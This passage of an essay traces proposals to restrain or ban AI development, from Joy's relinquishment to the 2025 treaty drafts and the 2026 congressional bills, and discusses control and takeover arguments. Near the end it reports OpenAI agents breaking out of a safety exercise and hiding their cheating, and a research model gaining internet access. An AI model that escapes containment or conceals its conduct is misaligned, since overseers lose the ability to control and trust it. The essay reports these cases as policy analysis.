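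The example of the prisoner shows that confinement is unreliable when the captors act on advice they do not understand. They could ask only for things they can check, such as mathematical proofs, but would then get much less from the machine. Both of Vinge's objections therefore depend on competition, since safe machines are possible but less useful. He thought people could still influence how the change began, and he hoped, without much confidence, that using computers to improve human intelligence might be safer than building separate minds.

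### Kaczynski's passage

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom the book named only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

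Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. The merit of that reasoning does not depend on who wrote it, and nothing in the passage justifies violence.

Kaczynski assumes that machines will one day do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually, he argues, the decisions needed to keep society running will be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

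The passage very closely resembles the argument of Butler's philosopher, who saw the servant imperceptibly becoming the master, though nothing in it indicates that Kaczynski had read *Erewhon*. Kaczynski also fills a gap in Butler's argument, in which the engines decided nothing, by arguing that people grow dependent on machines because the machines make the decisions.

Another weakness the passage shares with Butler's is that it covers only switching everything off at once. People could take back decisions one at a time, as long as enough people still knew how to make them. It is doubtful that they would, since on Kaczynski's assumption each decision they took back would turn out worse than when machines made it.

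Kaczynski also considers what would happen if people kept control. Large systems of machines would then belong to a tiny elite, which would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a kind one might keep them as contented as domestic animals. The Reverend Mother in *Dune* has a similar fear of people who own thinking machines.

### Joy's relinquishment

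Joy gave a short talk on the subject in October 1999. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed the talk as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, and the magazine Wired published an expanded version in April 2000. The expanded version covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics.

Joy thought these three fields were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas he expected knowledge alone to be enough for the new technologies. An accident or a single malicious person could then cause a disaster that only governments could have caused before. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which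 he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. It would then be "only a small step" to robots that made improved copies of themselves.

Joy considered two other remedies before proposing his own. The first was to leave the earth, but most people would have to stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. The second was to build a shield, such as the one Drexler had suggested, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it could attack the biosphere, as a body's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

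The remaining option was relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than Weizenbaum's rule about tasks, since it would prevent people from learning how to build the machines. Joy was uneasy about it because he had always valued the search for truth, but he thought avoiding extinction mattered more.

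Joy drew opposite lessons from two kinds of weapon. Physicists began the atomic bomb project because they feared Hitler would get the weapon, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy blamed momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that an arms race is very hard to end once it begins.

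His hopeful example was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. It did so because they were hard to invent but, once invented, would be easy for hostile states or terrorists to copy. International conventions followed, against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

The example is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly because the convention provides for no routine inspections. The United States also gave up fairly little, because it had thousands of nuclear warheads and little need of anthrax. Giving up advanced robots or genetic medicine would be a much greater sacrifice. Still, the American government was right that the country would be safer without these weapons even if others kept them, and that reasoning applies to any machine that threatens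 its owner as much as its owner's enemies.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be the hard part. In 1945 inspectors could largely separate military from commercial nuclear work, and they could detect radioactivity. The new technologies belonged mostly to companies, and the same laboratory might work on both a medicine and a plague. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in physical facilities, with new legal protection for companies' secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

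He did not say who would decide which knowledge was too dangerous, or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. His immediate request was only for a much larger public discussion. He also wrote that he would have to stop his own work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil, the inventor whose book had alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable, and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". But Joy had not asked people to give up all progress. Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* reports that Kurzweil himself favoured a narrower form of relinquishment, in which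 engineers might agree, for instance, not to build tiny machines that could replicate in the natural environment, while continuing with the rest of nanotechnology.

The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much to give up. A narrow rule means losing fewer benefits and is easier to accept. But it protects people only if the forbidden device is hard to build from permitted ones, and Joy feared that each small, sensible advance would bring the dangerous device closer.

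The philosopher Max More doubted that relinquishment could be enforced. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that people had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, and asked how they could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and compulsory relinquishment a "frightening dystopia". The comparison with nuclear weapons does less damage to the case for relinquishment than he thought, because many countries that could build them have not done so. A treaty that slows the spread of a weapon can be worth having even if it does not stop it completely. But Joy could not easily make this argument, because he believed that a single escaped replicator might destroy everything.

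Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people cannot agree even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge future inventions. This is a good objection to banning a technology because its overall effects might be bad. It is less convincing when the possible effect is extinction, because people can reject a substantial chance of dying from a machine without weighing all its benefits. They still have to estimate that chance, however, and Joy had little evidence to base an estimate on.

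The fullest reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They argued that he could see the technology coming but none of the things that might slow it, such as courts, regulators, protest movements and customers. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, accidents, regulation and treaties had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl".

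Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, add that experts in 1974 predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified food seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and consumer boycotts threw the industry into confusion.

The examples that Joy's critics gave support him on the central question, because they show people holding back a profitable technology. They are stronger evidence against Kurzweil's claim of inevitability than against Joy. But nobody had planned this restraint or made sure that it applied to the most dangerous uses. The opposition that slowed nuclear power stations had far less effect on nuclear weapons.

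Brown and Duguid also answered the argument about self-replication by saying that nothing copies itself in isolation. A seaweed spreads only where it finds suitable water and no predators. Early artificial replicators would likewise need carefully controlled conditions, which people could use to contain them. This reply holds for fragile machines but not for a robot intelligent enough to arrange its own conditions, which Brown and Duguid thought was a very long way off. They cited robotics experts at a conference in 2000 who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. They also said robots could not learn in any significant way, a claim that has held up worse than the rest of their case.

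They warned that exaggerating a danger does harm too. Thomas Malthus had calculated around 1800 that population would outgrow food, and his argument helped to justify the harsh English Poor Laws. The population grew sixfold in two centuries, not 256-fold, and farming kept pace. In their earlier article they had called such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies", which fail because people act on them. The term fits Malthus poorly, since on their own later account better farming and smaller urban families proved him wrong. Some warnings prevent what they predict and others are mistaken, and nobody can tell which kind a warning was just from the fact that the disaster didn't happen.

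According to Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, Joy continued to argue his case in articles and talks. Some people had told him that experts had discussed all this before, and in his original essay he had responded by asking whether those discussions had reached anyone. Although he and Kurzweil disagreed about whether to give up entire fields, in October 2005 they wrote an article together in The New York Times condemning the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they compared to publishing the design of a weapon.

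### Why safety researchers preferred design

Most people who began to work on the dangers of superintelligence around this time did not ask anyone to stop building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build one himself. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) argued that an AI would have no selfish desires unless somebody gave it some, so designers should build one that wanted to be friendly from the start rather than think of it as a hostile mind to be restrained.

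By 2008 Yudkowsky was much more worried, but he still preferred designing safe AI to giving the technology up. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* he sorted remedies by how many people had to cooperate. He thought remedies that fail if even one group defects, such as a worldwide halt to AI, were unworkable. Remedies that require persuading a majority, such as laws, might work if there were decades to do it. A small, talented group could solve a technical problem without persuading anyone. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, because faster computers make a dangerous AI easier to build.

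This reasoning makes design look easier than it is. A safe AI in one laboratory does not stop another laboratory from building an unsafe one. The small group's success would protect everybody only if its machine came first and was powerful enough to stop the others. The plan avoids the need for worldwide agreement only by giving one group's machine enormous power over the world.

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future potential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for a position between a ban and doing nothing. He argued that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development.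 For example, defences against self-replicating machines should be developed before the machines.

Bostrom repeated the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also conjectured there that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture, and Grace (2022) quotes it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Bostrom did not accept the conclusion, common among scientists, that it is futile to cut funding for a risky field since somebody else will do the work. Even if a machine is certain to arrive at some point, he argued, it matters whether people have learned to control it by then. His principle therefore allows restraint, though it is much easier to fund safety research than to slow anybody else down.

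In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described the ban in Butler's *Erewhon* and asked whether people should do the same with AI. He thought a ban would be very hard to achieve, because human-level AI would have immense economic value and much of the research consists of ideas and equations on whiteboards. Nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, or how to enforce a ban on them.

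Russell's alternative was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. One of his examples shows why this might help. A robot must decide whether to book a hotel for its owner, but does not know whether she will like it. The value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If the robot books at once, the average result is +10, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the booking and lets her switch it off, there is a 40% chance that she does, for a result of 0, and a 60% chance that she approves, for an average result of +30. The overall average is 0.6 × 30, or +18, so the robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

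This is a better answer to Wiener's problem of badly stated purposes than any of Asimov's laws, because the robot has a reason of its own to accept correction. But that reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what she wants, and disappears if it is sure she would approve. It also depends on her knowing what is good for her. And the design protects people only from machines whose makers adopt it. Design alone could not solve two problems that Russell raised. He accepted that someone could deliberately build a machine without such limits, and he worried, citing Forster's *The Machine Stops*, that people might let even safe machines do too much for them.

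### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, challenged this preference in December 2022. She wrote that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness. When that proved very hard, she said, they still refused to consider stopping the dangerous machines, because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought they should hold the two projects to the same standard. She also suspected less respectable motives, such as the fascination of the work, the hope of living long enough to benefit from AI, and a dislike of looking like Luddites.

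Grace first argued against the belief that valuable technologies are inevitable. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics had also slowed nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Biologists had organised their own moratorium on certain genetic experiments in the 1970s. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, although no treaty required them to.

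The list is good evidence against the claim that restraint never works. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies would give one country power over another, and those that would, such as nuclear weapons, have been restrained much less successfully. Several of the examples also make a mixed case for restraint. If the vaccine would have worked, a great many people may have died because of the ban on trials.

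Grace therefore took up the arms race separately, using a simple game between two players. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In this form of the game, building is always the better choice. She then supposed that if either player builds, there is some chance that the machine destroys both and each loses ten units. The table gives one player's average result, which is zero if neither builds.

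| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Only you build | Both build | Only your rival builds | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do whatever your rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does when the danger is below 45%, copy the rival between 45% and 90%, and refuse whatever the rival does above 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented, and one is particularly doubtful because it makes extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, building first is worthwhile only when the danger is below about 8%. But if the rival is certain to build, a player should still build too until the danger reaches 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

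The game thus supports much of Grace's argument. Over a wide range of risks, neither side gains by starting, so each could hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But it also shows that two governments that agree about the danger may both build if they distrust each other, and that a government that thinks the danger is 2% will build regardless of what anyone tells it.

Grace argued that agreement does not require a world government. No treaty is needed to stop people eating sand, because almost nobody wants to. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to deter them. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent slowdown. She added that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. These arguments work best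 when the danger is obvious, as it is with sand, because anyone who eats it finds out at once that it was a mistake.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2022 that even if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that a year might still be worth a great effort. Eight billion people would live through it, some of them working on safety, and governments and public opinion could change quickly, as they had in February 2020 at the start of the covid pandemic. She also thought delays from regulation and public distaste often lasted much longer than a year or two. She called it only a tentative guess that slowing down was right. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and a year in which computers improved while safety research stood still could leave people worse off.

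## Pauses, treaties and bans, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, three months after Katja Grace made her case for slowing AI down, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Butler's philosopher had the same fear, but the letter asked for much less than he did. Laboratories could go on improving their existing systems while outside experts helped to write safety rules and check that developers followed them. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

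More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. The letter also left its threshold vague. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different test from power, because a smaller model can be more powerful if it is better trained. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have applied either test with much confidence. The signatories did not explain why six months would be enough. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good, and nobody could know in advance how long that would take.

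Eliezer Yudkowsky had dismissed a worldwide halt as unworkable in 2008, but he called for one in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and he wanted an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

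Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the airstrikes. One pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that neither country had nuclear weapons. A third thought the plan reasonable for someone who believes catastrophe is 99% likely, as Yudkowsky does, but "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance below 20%. But a 20% chance that everyone dies would justify considerable risks, so the lower estimate alone does not make the plan insane. The better objection is that bombing a nuclear power could start a war that kills a great many people, and its government might then rebuild the data centre somewhere harder to hit.

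### How a treaty would work

By November 2023 campaigners had begun to draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months after the book, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a second version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents this version as one example of a possible agreement.

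Both drafts rely on the fact that training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, and move it to a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. People could still run existing AI systems, but the treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and require those between 10²² and 10²⁴ to be reported in advance.

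The limits on chips and on training reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone breaking the training limit in less time would have to hide a bigger cluster, and intelligence agencies might notice the chip purchases or the electricity use.

A new international agency would also investigate suspected violations. If a majority of its council approved an inspection, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Countries would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, as long as it stopped once the threat was over. The members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country that had refused to join would not have made that agreement and might well fight back.

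### A better mangle

The If Anyone Builds It treaty uses computing power as "an available proxy" for what AI systems can do, though a direct limit on abilities was the first preference. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but nobody can safely test for that, or reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

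The Erewhonians' 271-year limit was also a proxy for danger, and they chose the number so that the ban would include a mangle. The treaty's drafters had particular machines in mind too, and set their limit a little below the amount of computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. But computing power is a much better guide to danger than age, because AI systems trained with more of it are usually more capable, while a mangle is no more dangerous for being a recent invention.

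But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system trained within a limit of 10²⁴ operations could after two years be about as capable as one that had previously needed almost 10²⁵. After a little more than four years, it could match one that had needed 10²⁶. That is the threshold for "advanced" AI in a US Senate bill, S. 2938, according to the unofficial tracker CongressDocket.

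The If Anyone Builds It treaty would let the agency's director lower the limit at once, an option the Erewhonians lacked, although the council would have to approve the change within thirty days. Both drafts would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because otherwise ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations.

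The restriction on algorithm research would make Bill Joy's relinquishment of knowledge compulsory. It is the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily detect a researcher working on a new algorithm with pencil and paper. If that work produced a method that needed few chips, the rest of the treaty would not prevent its use either.

Scher and colleagues also want to act early, for much the same reason as Butler's philosopher, who thought machines would become harder to give up. They point out that chips are spreading and that governments may begin to hide large data centres. They also warn that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Unlike the philosopher, they can roughly estimate how fast one of these obstacles is growing. They thought their agreement would work technically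 if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. A year later, governments still have not adopted it.

### Rivals and permission to resume

Erewhon could keep its ban because mountains separated it from countries without one. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The margin may now be smaller. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

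They therefore propose that the United States and China jointly lead an agreement that eventually covers every country. The If Anyone Builds It treaty would instead have a fifteen-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Two governments can make decisions faster than fifteen, but other countries would have less reason to trust them. Neither draft relies on trust between members. The early authors mostly overlooked how to check on rivals, though Joy had wanted inspections.

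Butler's philosopher wanted to stop mechanical progress permanently, but Scher and colleagues would let AI development resume, perhaps after decades, once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems want what people want. They also suggest waiting for better protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Good had similarly proposed in 1962 that the United Nations control one machine.

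During a long halt, researchers allowed to train only small systems might not learn how to control large ones. They could then meet the safety conditions for the systems they have without knowing whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues could reply that this uncertainty is a reason to keep waiting, but then the halt might never end.

### A statement and a bill

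The campaign became much simpler in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether scientists and the public agreed, which makes it easy to sign even for people who disagree about treaties and airstrikes. Unlike most earlier proposals, it would require the public's consent even for a safe machine.

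In March 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, construction could resume only after Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium. The moratorium would be easy to enforce because a half-built data centre is hard to hide. But it could also block data centres that would serve hospitals as well as superintelligence developers, and companies could continue their research in the centres they already have.

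In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for offenders and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new federal department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, developers would have to pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that this means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

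| Proposal | What it would stop | Threshold | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training stronger AI | More powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | Large training runs | A falling limit on computing, no figure | Governments, by force if necessary | No date or condition |
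| Treaty on the book's website, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ operations | A new international agency | When no longer necessary |
| MIRI's second draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ operations | A coalition led by the US and China | After years of success in alignment, among other conditions |
| Statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | None | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
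| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations | A new US department | When the department is ready |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Human-level ability at a broad range of tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | A new US department | Never |

The permanent ban is the closest of these to the commandment in *Dune*, and it has the same difficulty with definitions. Sanders and Casar's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition would include a machine only as capable as a person, although most people use "superintelligence" for something far more capable. By some readings, the ban might already cover leading models.

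Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have these traits. An incident that Sanders and Casar cited when they announced the bill supports this objection. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating. The ban would cover those agents if deceiving people is enough to make a system illegal.

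The sponsors could answer that this is why they want a ban. According to their summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers might be able to keep a system if they could stop it from being deceptive. But nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, so in practice the rule might forbid most of the best models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. Sanders and Casar's bill would have the government seek international agreements, but the ban would not depend on them. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026)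 reported that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law.

### Stopping Good's explosion

In November, *Reason* reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a bill that would temporarily ban it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

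These proposals target what Good called an intelligence explosion, though he never suggested forbidding it. Nobody knows how fast it would go, but a ban would make the question less urgent, because people would have to design AI themselves and could take as long as they liked. Developers could still build AI for medicine, teaching or anything else that does not improve AI.

The weakness of a ban on AI building AI is that AI already helps to build it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports a figure from the company's securities filing. Legislators would have to decide whether the ban begins when a machine writes code that an engineer has asked for, when it chooses which experiment to run, or only when it designs a successor without help. Companies could easily evade a narrow rule by having an employee approve each step, while a broad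 rule would forbid much of the industry's ordinary programming. Inspectors would also have to examine closely how a company works, since counting its chips would not show whether people or machines are making the decisions.

### A company stops itself

OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause without a law requiring it. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), the company announced on 18 August that it was suspending some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains these models without a live internet connection and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

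The pauses had a clear cause and a specific remedy, and OpenAI remained one of the leading developers, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But the pauses were short, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and its rivals had no obligation to join.

A switch that can stop a machine in 35 seconds also does not answer Wiener's objection, because somebody has to know when to use it. In the July incident, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

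The same release says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its first pause sixteen days earlier. Still, a company that judges its own safeguards has a strong commercial reason to conclude that it doesn't need to stop.

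### What a ban on superintelligence leaves alone

Butler's philosopher would have found most of these proposals too narrow. He feared that people would gradually lose control to useful machines, but a ban on superintelligence forbids only a machine that does not yet exist. Two recent papers make arguments close to his.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve because they vary, pass features on to later versions, and spread at different rates. In his view, companies and armies will choose the systems that do the most with the least supervision. He expects this competition to favour systems that are good at gaining influence and deceiving people, even if no one wants those traits. Butler had also thought that rivalry between people would drive the evolution of machines, but he did not explain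 why useful machines would develop aims that harm people.

The explanation is plausible when buyers cannot see the harmful trait. If they can see it, they may select against it, as people bred friendly dogs by keeping the ones that did not bite. Much therefore depends on whether users can tell an honest machine from one that only seems honest. Hendrycks proposes designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and encouraging cooperation among developers, so he does not treat the outcome as inevitable.

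In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any machine trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, may care less about what its citizens want. Similar changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another until people could not reverse them.

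Butler argued that people depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions would stop needing people. Their argument is weaker where people have power that does not depend on their work. Pensioners, for example, vote and own property, and governments try hard to please them, though in countries where most other adults work.

Both papers closely resemble Butler's treatise, though this is not evidence that they drew on it. The resemblance does expose a gap in the present campaigns. Scher and colleagues deliberately preserve people's access to existing AI, which makes their agreement far less painful than Erewhon's ban. But people could keep handing work and decisions to those systems throughout the halt, and by the end might find it much harder to do without them.

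### The case against stopping

Supporters of restraint admit many of its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would give up useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, end the American lead and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but made work more productive and created better-paid ones. This is a fair reply to fears about employment, but it has less bearing on the fear of losing control, because cars and ordinary computers gave people little reason for that fear.

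The losses would also fall on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients who might have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. Casar has said his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A narrow ban would preserve many of these benefits, but not those that only the most capable systems could provide.

Rivalry between countries remains the most common objection to stopping. According to Roll Call, President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." He may be right if a superintelligence would obey its owner, and a country that stopped alone would then be taking a serious risk. But if nobody could control it, building it first would bring no advantage. The two sides disagree more about whether superintelligence could be controlled than about whether rivalry exists.

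Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly favoured attempting a slowdown if other countries took part. In terms of Grace's game, they would do whatever their rivals do. Such promises commit the companies to nothing until somebody arranges for the others to stop, but they are evidence that a verified agreement would change what these companies did. In November Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", though Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that he gave no details.

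Opponents also fear that officials who track chips, monitor training and keep lists of researchers to enforce a treaty could use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Their argument is strong if such a machine is near, but if it is far off, the treaty would create surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

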